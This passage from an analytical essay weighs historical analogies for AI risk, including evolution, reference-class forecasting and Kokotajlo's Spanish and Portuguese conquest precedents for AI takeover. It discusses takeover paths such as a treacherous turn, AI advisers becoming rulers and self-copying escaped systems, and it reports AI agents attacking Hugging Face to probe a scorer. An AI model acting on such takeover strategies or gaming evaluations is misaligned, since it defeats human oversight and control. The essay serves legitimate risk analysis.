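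Developers do not waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result. To reproduce the human case, Pope says, they would have to build a second learning process inside the first, give it billions of times more optimising power than the first, leave human values out of its objective and let it run without supervision. He thinks this would be a bad idea even for someone who cares only about capability. In Bartha's terms, Pope has identified the critical feature of the source case and argued that the target lacks it.

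Pope imagines a car maker, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Investigators discover that the company uses landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers don't, so they can learn nothing from the explosions. Pope concludes that once people understand why human abilities took off, and know that the cause is absent from AI development, they should not cite evolution in forecasts of AI progress, even as an illustration.

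*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls it quite a leap to dismiss a past case because its mechanism is understood and doesn't apply directly to AI. It notes that this standard would rule out most arguments from reference classes, and that sceptics don't propose it elsewhere. The complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't make the comparison valid. If the cause of a past outcome is absent from AI, the remaining similarities are not evidence that AI will lead to the same outcome, and sceptics should apply that rule to their own precedents.

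A better reply is that Pope may have the cause wrong. Another critic wrote that his essay was misleading about evolutionary history, and singled out his claim that what animals learn dies with them. Young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders, and many songbirds learn their songs from adults. If other species also pass learning between generations, then doing so can't fully explain why human abilities took off. Perhaps humans crossed some threshold in how accurately they passed on what they learned, or how much of it. Nobody would then know which features of the human case were critical, and the analogy would be weaker evidence for either side.

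The disagreement also depends on how broadly people describe the cause. If it was specifically that a billionfold waste of learning suddenly eased, AI training has nothing like it. But the cause can also be described more broadly as a learner beginning to build on what earlier learners had found, and that could happen with AI. Pope himself thinks AI systems could make a fast leap by contributing to AI research or by seeking out training data that gives them useful new skills. He calls both routes vaguely similar to human culture, but expects smaller jumps that researchers can study in advance.

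Pope also expects safety methods to survive such jumps. He lists eight methods for aligning models and eleven recent technical advances, and doesn't expect any advance to interfere catastrophically with any method. That is evidence about AI itself, which is better than evidence about early humans. But people made all eleven advances, so he is extrapolating from human research to research done by machines. His list also describes the methods of 2023.

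### What does evolution show about goals?

The argument about goals starts from the mismatch between what natural selection favours and what people want, which Miller illustrates with contraception. Supporters of the comparison describe people as a system trained in one environment and then moved to another, where it behaves in ways its training did not favour.

Pope replies that human brains keep learning throughout life. Someone born in a city today learns there from scratch, with a brain of much the same design as an ancient human's, rather than being trained on the savannah and then moved to the city. Ancient and modern people are therefore like two models trained separately on different data, and it is no surprise that they behave differently. Pope thinks learning within one lifetime is a more informative comparison for AI training, because a child's brain, like a neural network, changes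 directly in response to feedback, whereas natural selection changes only the genes that help build the brain.

One forum user answered that genes are the most fixed thing about people, and were shaped mostly by conditions before farming and industry. On this view, genes correspond to a trained model, and what a person learns in life corresponds to the lighter adjustments developers make afterwards. The two sides disagree about which part of a person to match with which part of an AI system. A table of similarities can't settle the disagreement, because one can be drawn up neatly for either matching.

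Pope's objection is strongest against the inference about a change of environment. It is weaker against the more modest claim that a process can select for one thing and produce a mind that wants another. Early humans presumably did not aim to leave copies of their genes, since they had no idea what genes were. They wanted food, sex, status and the safety of their children. This gap between what selection favoured and what people wanted existed long before contraception. Pope would attribute it to the two-level process, in which selection shaped a learner and the learner acquired its own values. That explanation weakens the inference to AI, but evolution is still a counterexample to the claim that a mind must want whatever its selection process favoured.

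### Thirteen takeovers out of a thousand

Evolution is one case. How much a longer list adds as evidence depends on how its compiler found the cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that history contains 1,000 encounters between a stronger group and a weaker one. There would be 30 takeovers if the stronger group took over in 3% of them, and 300 if it took over in 30%. A writer who went looking for takeovers could list 13 at either rate, so the list wouldn't help readers tell which rate was true.

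The list disproves the claim that the stronger group never succeeds, but it gives almost no evidence of how often that happens, because a determined writer would almost certainly find 13 examples in either world. A sceptic could just as easily list 13 encounters in which the stronger group failed, since there are 970 in the first world and 700 in the second. Miller's catalogue of precedents has the same limitation.

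Twenty encounters chosen at random would be much better evidence about the takeover rate than 13, or even 30, chosen because of how they ended. A random sample of 20 should contain about six takeovers if the rate is 30%, and usually one or none if it is 3%. Exactly six takeovers would be about 10,000 times as probable at a 30% rate as at a 3% rate.

The historical record can distort the rate even when the historian is careful. Suppose the true rate is 3%, with 30 takeovers and 970 failures, and chroniclers recorded every takeover but only a tenth of the failures. A historian who counted all 127 recorded cases would get a rate of about 24%, eight times the true figure. The record can also understate the rate if some takeovers left nobody to record them.

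### Which past cases belong with AI?

Even with a complete historical record, people would still have to choose which cases to compare with AI. Suppose one forecaster regards AI as a new technology and another regards it as a more capable species. Both use Laplace's rule of succession to make a forecast from a short record. If an outcome occurred in *k* of *n* past cases, the rule estimates the chance that it will occur in the next one as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

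The first forecaster lists 50 major technologies, none of which wiped out humanity, and estimates a risk of 1/52, or about 2%. The second forecaster lists four other human species that once shared the planet with *Homo sapiens*, including the Neanderthals. All four died out, so the estimate is 5/6, or about 83%. These lists are only illustrations, and researchers still disagree about why the other human species disappeared. But both forecasters applied the same rule correctly and got answers about 80 percentage points apart. Averaging them gives 43%, which is an improvement only if there is some reason to give the two lists equal weight.

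Forecasters who choose the technology class usually assume that humans will go on deciding how to use AI, as they do with other tools, while those who choose the species class assume that AI systems will have their own aims and compete with humans. So they disagree about what future AI systems will be like, which is also the question that the abstract argument is about. Past cases can't settle that question, because forecasters have to answer it before they can choose which cases to use.

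Some forum writers call a dispute over which reference class to use "reference class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other's class with one of its own. One participant suggested that a reference class is useful to the extent that nobody disputes it, and that citing a disputed one is no better than offering an analogy. Few classes proposed for advanced AI would meet this standard.

A more systematic approach is to use several classes and show how the answer depends on them. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected classes of events that, judged in advance, might plausibly include an extinction or takeover caused by superhuman AI. He used them to derive starting probabilities, which he encourages readers to adjust. Choosing and weighing the classes still takes judgement, but readers can see the choices and check whether the result changes much when one class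 is removed.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI is a normal technology, whose effects spread gradually. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a transformation can be gradual and still unlike any before it. The objection is logically sound, because speed of adoption is only one feature of a technology, and it matters most to questions about how much time people will have to react. A slow change could give institutions decades to adapt and still end with machines making most of the important decisions.

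### Should people stop using analogies?

Some people would rather drop analogies than have such disputes. In 2024, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum called for detailed arguments about AI systems instead, but still accepted analogies as illustrations and as examples in a reference class. The critic argued that only examples in a reference class support a conclusion about the world, and that people who use them should search for all the relevant ones, including those that suggest an unwelcome answer.

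The critic mainly complained that people choose analogies for the images they evoke. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra had repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its owner's face as an adult. The critic asked why she had not chosen a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-raised animal can turn dangerous, but nothing has yet shown that AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog.

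One reply was that the golden retriever is the more selective choice, since humans have domesticated very few species. The critic answered that nobody breeds chimpanzees for good behaviour, whereas gradient descent selects AI systems for it. The exchange was productive because it moved from two animals that seemed equally arbitrary to selection for behaviour, a feature that could affect the outcome. People can then ask how closely that selection resembles breeding, and whether it favours good behaviour or only the appearance of it.

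Other replies defended analogies more generally. One commenter argued that stating an analogy openly exposes its assumptions. The critic had described future AI systems as "born directly into our society" and as friends to hundreds of millions of people. The commenter thought this implicitly compared AI to children, who mostly grow up to share their parents' world, and that an explicit comparison would have been easier to challenge. The critic answered that the passage was meant to be evocative and was not part of the argument.

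Another reply, which drew on the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, was that nobody can think without analogies. Even the technical vocabulary of AI consists partly of old analogies, such as "neural network", "reward" and "attention". This shows that a complete ban would be impossible, which the critic hadn't asked for, but it doesn't show that any particular analogy is sound. One researcher in the discussion offered a more useful standard. He said he used analogies as shorthand for mechanisms he could also write out abstractly, almost as computer code. Someone who can't do this for a historical case probably doesn't know why it should apply to AI.

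Another defence of analogies was that they can suggest hypotheses without proving them. Some people compare aligning an AI to aiming a rocket, where a small early error can produce a large miss. A commenter thought this should not persuade anyone that humanity is doomed, since steering an object through space may have little in common with steering a process of thought. But the comparison does raise the question of whether AI systems share the features that make rockets hard to control. Researchers could then look for those features, much as Franklin went from a list of similarities to an experiment.

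Critics of AI risk also use analogies. Two prominent optimists have argued that aligning an AI is much like aligning a human, but easier, because developers can read and change all of a network's weights. A commenter asked why anyone should accept that the two are alike, since humans may be born with tendencies that make them easier to teach. One critic of AI risk complained in turn that forum users object far more to comparisons with domesticated animals than to comparisons with aliens, even though we have no experience of aliens. If that impression is right, those users hold reassuring comparisons to a stricter standard than alarming ones.

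One commenter proposed that writers should give two plausible analogies and explain where AI falls between them. In the evolution debate, writers would discuss both natural selection and learning within a lifetime. Readers would then at least know that another comparison was available and why the writer preferred the first. This takes little effort, though a writer could still pair a favourite analogy with a weak one.

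### Is AI too different for any precedent?

An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 made the opposite complaint, that people worried about AI are too quick to reject history. According to the essay, they answer any reassuring base rate by saying that AI is different, and they do this in three ways. They put superintelligence outside every existing reference class, they assume that enough intelligence would overcome any obstacle, and they describe the future system so vaguely that it can differ from the precedent in whatever way the argument requires.

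If no past case or present system can count against a belief, evidence can't correct it. The essay suggested that this is why well-informed people with the same facts can put the risk at 1% or at 50%. It added that scholars still disagree about how much the internet contributed to economic output and what ended slavery, even with full archives. If people can't explain the past with that much evidence, it argued, they should expect to do worse when they predict an unprecedented system by reasoning alone.

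The complaint is valid against anyone who argues only that "AI is different". But the point about archives also weakens arguments from history, because an analogy is no more reliable than the explanation of its source case. If historians can't agree about what ended slavery, nobody can be sure which features of that case to look for in another. The essay's evidence should lower confidence in both historical and abstract arguments, and it doesn't clearly favor either.

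One commenter argued that past technologies may be a good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but a poor guide to whether it will automate all mental work. Electricity, television and the telephone never did that, and nobody had reason to expect them to, but there is a much clearer way AI could. The commenter granted that this kind of reasoning can go badly wrong, but thought that for some questions there was nothing better.

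The best answer is to say exactly how AI differs and why that difference would change the outcome. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, does this in response to Narayanan and Kapoor. It disputes six specific claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly, that the speed of progress is strictly limited, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, and that people can control AI systems adequately without aligning them. Evidence can count for or against several of these claims. For example, if companies and governments adopt advanced systems slowly, the group will have been wrong to dispute the first.

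People who reject a precedent because AI is too different from it should apply the same standard to precedents they like. If AI is too different from earlier technologies for a good outcome to be informative, it may also be too different from earlier conquerors for a bad outcome to be informative. Someone could still accept one precedent and reject the other, but they would need to show that the difference breaks the causal connection in the one they reject and not in the one they accept.

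### Evidence from AI systems themselves

People can now examine AI systems directly for some questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked at how AI agents being tested at OpenAI came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The investigators judged from the agents' recorded reasoning that the main motive seemed to be learning how an automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

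The incident is evidence about the goals of actual AI systems, which no conquest or bank failure could provide because the people involved had human motives. However, recorded reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a system acted, and one incident can't establish how often such behaviour occurs.

The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, the question most relevant to the evolution comparison. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular training runs that reinforced it, and whether it emerged suddenly. If a run had rewarded cheating, the developers would have got roughly what they selected for, although not what they intended. The case would look more like the gap between what natural selection favoured and what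 humans want if investigators found a persistent aim that no run had rewarded.

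## What do the Spanish and Portuguese conquests show about AI takeover?

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century are relevant to how much power an AI system would need to take control, whereas the evolution comparison is about what goals it might have. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a system might need much less power than people assume. Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, had read only Wikipedia articles on the subject when he wrote the essay. He warned that he was not a historian and that a few case studies could suggest something about AI but not prove it.

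Kokotajlo was answering a view he had heard from several people who think about AI risk, that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined. A new AI system in a laboratory has almost no money or weapons, so on this view it would need the backing of a country like China or the United States, or it would have to grow much faster than everyone else. He calls one version "The China Argument". It holds that China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI system would have to be enormously more capable than any person to do so.

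The dispute affects estimates of risk. Kokotajlo later complained about a report in which the researcher Joe Carlsmith gave misaligned AI only a 40% chance of taking over, even if it had already escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who thinks small forces can grow quickly would give a higher estimate.

### Three small expeditions

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and its capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. He then marched back to the coast, defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards, who fled with heavy losses to Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the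 Aztecs. Cortés returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and the city fell that August.

Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, just after a civil war and an epidemic. He promised the emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then captured him in an ambush at their meeting and gave orders through him for months. After killing Atahualpa, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and ruled through puppet emperors. One of these, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but couldn't retake the capital. Inca resistance lasted until 1572.

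Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who tried to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing the main ports around it. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. His assault on Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, failed in 1513, and he didn't secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Kokotajlo therefore overstates his success by saying that he had completed the plan by 1513. Still, Albuquerque had taken Goa and Malacca by then, without help from plague or civil war.

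Kokotajlo argues from these cases that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, technology and cunning that are "better but not that much better", little knowledge of the region, and fighting among its own members. He concludes that a small AI taking over the world, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people sometimes think. This conclusion is suitably modest, since the cases show only that such conquests are possible.

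### Technology, cunning and experience

Kokotajlo doesn't think better weapons can fully explain the conquests. He asks readers to suppose that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico, even though they knew the country much better than he did. He suggests that the conquerors also relied on strategic and diplomatic cunning, which they had gained from experience. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. The people they attacked had never dealt with anything similar.

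Kokotajlo later tested parts of this explanation. Before reading a long history of the two Spanish conquests, he published predictions with probabilities, and he graded them afterwards. He had been 90% confident that Pizarro modelled his strategy on Cortés's, and he learned that Pizarro had even interviewed Cortés beforehand. The Incas had heard nothing of what happened to the Aztecs. Both findings support the explanation from experience. Mexico fits it less well, because the Aztecs gathered very good intelligence on Cortés from the moment he reached their territory, which surprised Kokotajlo.

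The gap in military technology may also have been wider than the essay allows. One commenter quoted a military historian who describes Native American armies as thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia. In his view, the decisive advantages were old ones, such as horses, steel and disciplined formations, many of which a Roman legion would have had. In a June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo replied to a similar point about armour by saying that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that plenty of them died in battle.

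Both descriptions could be accurate, since an army can have a large advantage and still lose men. But Kokotajlo's lesson requires the advantage to be small, and "not that much better" doesn't specify an amount. Nobody can say whether the gap between steel and obsidian was larger or smaller than the gap between a future AI system and a competent general staff. The Portuguese case doesn't support the lesson much either. The same military historian says that local ships could not beat Portuguese warships, which let Portugal control the region's sea trade. That is a large advantage at sea, and Portugal's gains were mostly ports.

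### How much did disease matter?

The most important objection to the essay came from the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, who argued that the American empires fell mainly because of smallpox and other diseases to which Europeans had acquired immunity. An epidemic killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war began as a struggle over the succession. In Barnett's view, even a technologically primitive group could have taken over if it had been immune to a disease that was killing everyone else. He thought the conquests were a reason to worry about AI systems that create pandemics, but offered little evidence about small advantages in technology or strategy.

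Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. Barnett answered that capturing ports is an ordinary military achievement and so a poor precedent for a takeover. Kokotajlo responded that Malacca was a city-state whose army and population were both much larger than Albuquerque's force, so its fall was a conquest in its own right. Kokotajlo seems right about Malacca, but a campaign for ports can't show what would have happened to the Aztecs or Incas without smallpox.

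His other reply was that the invaders should still lose even if disease killed 90% of the empire's people. An empire of five million has 10,000 inhabitants for each of 500 invaders, and 1,000 for each would survive. Barnett thought this reply was based on a misunderstanding of what so many deaths do to a society. He said that such a society "basically stops existing" because its chain of command collapses, and that he could imagine an Inca expedition taking Madrid if 90% of Spaniards had died.

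Another participant restated the disagreement in numbers. Kokotajlo was assuming that a society that loses 90% of its people loses about 90% of its power, while Barnett thought it loses more like 99.9%, because the survivors can no longer coordinate. Suppose we use population as a rough measure of strength, and a society starts out 10,000 times as strong as its invaders. After losing 90% of its people, it would still be 1,000 times as strong on Kokotajlo's assumption, but only ten times as strong on Barnett's, which would make its defeat much less surprising.

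However, the 90% figure is too high for Mexico in 1521. It usually refers to losses over about a century of repeated epidemics, and Kokotajlo himself later recalled that the first one killed closer to half. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, after Cortés had taken Moctezuma hostage, and struck Tenochtitlan after the Spaniards had fled. So it can't explain how Cortés got into the palace, but it killed Moctezuma's successor and weakened the city before the final siege. In Peru, the epidemic came before the invasion and helped create the divisions that Pizarro exploited.

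Two other comparisons could help to separate the effects of disease and technology, but neither does so fully. Barnett noted that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had technology no better than that of the Aztecs and Incas. But disease hindered Europeans there, and quinine later helped them survive malaria, so the African case doesn't isolate the effect of technology. Kokotajlo suggested looking at the Black Death, which killed a comparable share of Europeans, and predicted that small groups of outsiders had rarely seized power in the turmoil. Even if that is right, the plague also struck Europe's neighbours, so there was no healthy, immune rival to invade.

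Disease may also have mattered by changing who held power among the victors. It killed people on both sides of the war in Mexico, including Tlaxcalan leaders, but mostly spared the Spaniards. Spanish accounts describe Cortés settling the succession in towns whose rulers had died. According to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, many Indigenous people took the epidemic as a sign that God favoured the invaders. Kokotajlo had expected to find evidence that disease helped the Spaniards keep control afterwards, but reported that he probably had not found any.

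In response to these criticisms, Kokotajlo added a caveat to his essay, saying that small forces can conquer large regions "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew it after reading what he called "three giant history books" and declared his original claims correct. He should have kept the caveat, because both American empires were in serious trouble during the conquests. It weakens his argument only slightly, since, as he pointed out himself, civil wars and periods of unrest are common, and an AI system might soon have one to exploit.

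### Who fought the war?

By the essay's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 0.5 to 1.2% of the army that attacked Tenochtitlan in 1521. Historians have made this central to their accounts. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a few vastly outnumbered Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he presents the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

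Restall has since estimated that 200 native soldiers fought against the Aztecs for every Spaniard, and that the combined force was four to five times as large as the Aztec army. Kirkus Reviews reports these figures in an article on his later book, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. If they are correct, the Aztecs were heavily outnumbered by the end of the war. The essay's estimate of the Aztec army ranges from 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, which is too wide to show which side was larger.

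The Tlaxcalans were the most important of these allies. They had kept their independence from the Aztec empire for decades, and they fought the Spaniards before joining them. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies, who supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, local knowledge, food and a safe place to retreat. But the Tlaxcalans had not overthrown the Aztecs on their own, and the Spaniards seem to have shifted a balance of power that was already unstable.

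Historians have also discarded the story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) traces one of its first printed versions to a 1552 book by Francisco López de Gómara, once Cortés's secretary, who had never been to the Americas. According to Globeistan's *Fifth Sun by Camilla Townsend review*, Townsend later pointed out that Cortés never mentioned such a welcome in his letters at the time. Kokotajlo's essay rejects the story too. His argument is stronger if the story is false, because the conquerors then defeated rulers who knew they were dealing with human beings and made reasonable decisions.

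Newer research casts doubt on another part of Kokotajlo's case. He thought Cortés had at least a 10% chance of winning without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50%, partly because Cortés had "actually ruled all Mexico for several months" before it arrived. Kokotajlo was reading William Prescott's history from the 1840s. Restall argues that the story of Moctezuma's surrender comes mostly from a self-flattering letter from Cortés to the king of Spain, and that Moctezuma was trying to use the Spaniards to strengthen his own position. If Restall is right, Cortés may have largely invented his months of rule.

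When a commenter recommended Restall to Kokotajlo, he replied that such books sounded more tendentious than Prescott's, though he thought *Seven Myths* worth reading. His other two sources were *1493*, by the journalist Charles Mann, and a history of the Portuguese whose title he couldn't remember for certain. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of newer scholarship, describes historians who work from documents in Indigenous languages and reject popular explanations based on technology and disease. Their work challenges both Barnett and Kokotajlo, who focused mainly on what the invaders brought with them.

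### Winning through allies

The native armies weaken the claim that a tiny force can defeat a huge one, but they support Kokotajlo's other claim, that a small group can end up in charge of a coalition that does most of the fighting. In his talk he described takeover as a diplomatic process of persuading people to obey. People tend to side with whoever they expect others to side with, so each victory brings more allies for the next battle. For AI, he suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down those who don't.

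Someone in the discussion of the talk pointed out that this process makes the ratio of 10,000 to one misleading. The richest people in the world had enough of an edge to stay at the top of an enterprise that could grow to world scale, but they are not a million times cleverer or harder-working than average. Likewise, if each ally helps to win the next, the size of a conquest depends mostly on how far the process can spread, and is little evidence of how superior the conqueror was. Kokotajlo agreed. If they are right, the argument about whether disease reduced the ratio to 1,000 or to ten was partly about the wrong quantity.

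Another participant asked why nobody has conquered the whole world if conquest makes further conquest easier. Kokotajlo answered that communication and loyalty become harder to maintain as an empire grows. A third person had estimated that large premodern empires rarely exceeded about 60 million people, and that the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split within a generation. An AI system that could copy itself and send messages around the world in seconds might avoid some of these limits if its copies stayed loyal to each other.

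The coalition also has to end with the newcomer in control, which is the hardest part to explain. Kokotajlo asks why an ambitious local ruler didn't use the divided Spaniards to defeat his own enemies and then take power himself. His explanation is partly cunning but "mostly other things". One of these, according to Carballo, was that the allies expected a familiar arrangement and misjudged what Spain wanted. A central Mexican power normally demanded tribute from the states it defeated but left their politics, religion and economies largely alone, whereas Spain was building an empire that controlled its subjects directly.

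This mistake is the most useful part of the Mexican case for thinking about AI. A company or government might adopt a powerful system to beat a rival, expecting a tool or at worst a demanding supplier, and realize too late that it had misjudged the relationship. Kokotajlo also considers the conquests precedents for what AI safety researchers call a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop cooperating. The Spaniards later broke treaties with their allies.

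Through the alliance, however, the Tlaxcalans won recognition as a semi-autonomous "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century. They went on fighting alongside the Spaniards from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. For decades after 1521, Spain ruled much of Mexico through local elites and existing systems of tribute. The historian J. H. Elliott, quoted in University of Warwick lecture notes, says that by 1540 Spanish sovereignty on the mainland was more effective in some regions than in others.

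A critic on the forum argued that "conquest" is therefore the wrong word. Kokotajlo replied that complete control matters less than the moment when the losing side can no longer throw the invaders out. This is a sensible way to think about an AI takeover too, but that moment is hard to identify even in hindsight. Manco Inca besieged Cuzco in 1536, four years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa, and it isn't obvious that he was bound to fail.

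### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases, and replied that three such successes from one small region in one period could hardly be a coincidence. He added that the conquistadors did not have "many failed attempts and a few successes". He also said that he had started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a similar story elsewhere, and then discovered Albuquerque. This was a real prediction, but it was easy to confirm because he was searching for a success in an age of European expansion.

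After his talk, someone asked about would-be conquistadors who failed. He guessed that six to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The failures were more varied than that.

| Expedition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | Maya fighters killed about half of his 110 or so men, and he died of his wounds |
| Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | The garrison beat off his assault |
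| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | Calusa fighters drove out his settlers and fatally wounded him |
| Portuguese ships, southern China, 1521–22 | Ming fleets defeated them |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 | Maya resistance defeated two attempts at conquest |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | About 300 men marched inland, and four survivors reached Mexico eight years later |
| Almagro, Chile, 1535–37 | He found no rich empire and turned back |
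| De Soto, North America, 1539–43 | He died on the way, and about half of his 600 or so men survived |

Pánfilo de Narváez, whose force Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, later led an expedition to Florida. He had weapons similar to Cortés's and years of experience in the Caribbean, but he had no powerful allies in Florida and soon ran out of food. His failure shows that technology and experience were not enough by themselves.

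Like Kokotajlo's list of successes, this list of failures can't provide a success rate, but it does show that he was wrong to say there were few failed attempts. In partial defence of his argument, most of these expeditions never found an empire to take over, and the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec and the Inca, both fell.

Their size and organisation may have been part of the problem. A conqueror could capture one ruler, win over his discontented subjects and use the existing system of tribute and labour. The Maya of Yucatán had no single ruler to capture. Spain took the north of the peninsula on its third attempt, in the 1540s, but the last independent Maya kingdom, further south, survived until 1697. The Warwick notes list centralised Indigenous government among the explanations for Spain's success, together with technology, disease and division. But Ming China was also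 centralised and easily defeated the Portuguese, so centralisation seems to have been dangerous mainly when subjects were unhappy or the throne was disputed.

### Societies that fared differently

Societies that met a stronger power and kept some control over their future are as informative as those that lost everything. The philanthropic grantmaker Claire Zabel compares several cases in *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*. She writes as a layperson, drawing on a novel about the Aztecs, some background reading and conversations with AI systems, and she asks historians to improve on her notes.

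British colonisation was terrible for the Indigenous peoples of both Australia and New Zealand, but Zabel thinks Aboriginal Australians fared noticeably worse than Māori. British officials treated Australia as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody. In New Zealand, the Crown signed the Treaty of Waitangi with many Māori chiefs in 1840. The chiefs gave up far more sovereignty in the English version than in the Māori version, and Māori later lost the vast majority of their land. But they kept some legal recognition and remained a more cohesive political and cultural group than Aboriginal Australians.

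Zabel suggests several reasons. Māori had quickly acquired firearms through trade, could field larger forces and built sophisticated fortifications, so fighting them was clearly expensive. They also had chiefs the British could negotiate with, and were more valuable trading partners. Finally, the British settled New Zealand about 50 years later than Australia, when the treatment of Aboriginal people had become an embarrassment and a religious humanitarian movement had gained influence in Britain.

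The two cases differ in so many ways that it is impossible to say which difference mattered most. The weaker side could affect some of these differences, for example by adopting the newcomers' technology, learning their language and factions, and showing how damaging a fight would be without provoking one. But the humanitarian movement was a change in the stronger side's values. Developers have some influence over an AI system's values because they train it, whereas Māori had no comparable influence over the British.

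Zabel found that even with centuries of hindsight she couldn't say what Moctezuma should have done. Killing Cortés might have given the Aztecs more time, or it might have led to a worse invasion. A commenter thought that an early alliance, like Tlaxcala's, was clearly the best strategy. Zabel replied that this was much less obvious at the time, because the Aztecs couldn't easily tell what the Spaniards wanted, and Cortés was acting without the king's approval. It also isn't clear that everyone could have followed Tlaxcala's example, since the Spaniards rewarded the Tlaxcalans for helping to defeat someone else.

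Kokotajlo's example of a society that did well is Japan in the 1850s. The American commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to force the country to open its ports. Japan had largely isolated itself, but its government followed foreign affairs through Dutch and Chinese visitors to Nagasaki, and the Dutch had warned it that Perry was coming. Before checking, Kokotajlo predicted that Japan's ruler would have stayed well away from the Americans, unlike Moctezuma and Atahualpa with the Spanish, and he was right. He concludes that Japan was far behind in technology but not in experience.

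Kokotajlo is mistaken to say that Japan modernised without a change of regime. The shogun's government signed humiliating treaties and collapsed in 1868, and its successors carried out most of the modernisation. Perry wanted ports and trade, and had no plan to conquer the country. Kokotajlo acknowledges that American restraint and Japanese unity may have mattered more than experience. Japan did remain independent, and it had time to copy the technology that threatened it. People facing an AI system that improves every few months might not have that time.

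### How is AI unlike a conqueror?

Cortés came from outside Mexico, and nobody there had any influence over his goals, whereas an AI system would come from the society it might displace. Its developers choose what to train it on, test it before release and can usually switch it off. The Aztecs would have been in a much stronger position with similar control over Cortés. This difference is a disanalogy in Bartha's sense, because the conquerors succeeded partly by hiding their intentions and using unfamiliar methods.

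How reassuring this is depends on how well the controls work. During one of OpenAI's own tests, its agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers also give AI systems advantages that no invader had. The Spaniards arrived knowing almost nothing about Mexico and had to talk their way into the palace. AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and companies and governments are connecting them to their own networks because the systems are useful.

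The conquerors also wanted gold, land, status, converts and living people to work for them. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that the colonial analogy fails because AI doesn't want resources and produces nothing until a person prompts it. The writer instead compared AI to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which people bred by accident through careless use of a powerful tool. The conquests are no evidence about what an AI system would want. But a system given a task can take many steps that nobody requested, so the claim about prompts doesn't settle whether the analogy fails.

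The difference in motives could also make an AI takeover worse than the conquests. Spain needed Indigenous labour, which gave it a reason to keep its subjects alive, although it treated them brutally and disease killed most of them. A misaligned AI with robots to do its work might have no such reason. The conquests are poor evidence for or against this possibility.

Finally, Cortés and Pizarro had a powerful country behind them. Kokotajlo stresses that they received little help from home during the conquests, but he notes that their claim to represent a great king won them audiences and respect. He adds that Cortés was bluffing when he promised reinforcements, because the troops on their way were coming to arrest him. Ships did bring more men, horses and gunpowder, and Spain sent settlers and officials for centuries afterwards. A single escaped AI system would have no such backing unless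 it could copy itself, build its own industry or find human sponsors. Kokotajlo suggests that it could tell people that all later AI systems would make the same recommendations, so they might as well accept its terms, but nobody knows whether that would work.

### Which claims hold up?

Kokotajlo is right that a group can begin a takeover without having more power than everyone else combined. Cortés started with 500 men and gained the rest of his strength from allies who had their own reasons to fight. His coalition still had to be stronger than the Aztecs by the end, but that is no reason to dismiss an AI system because it starts out small.

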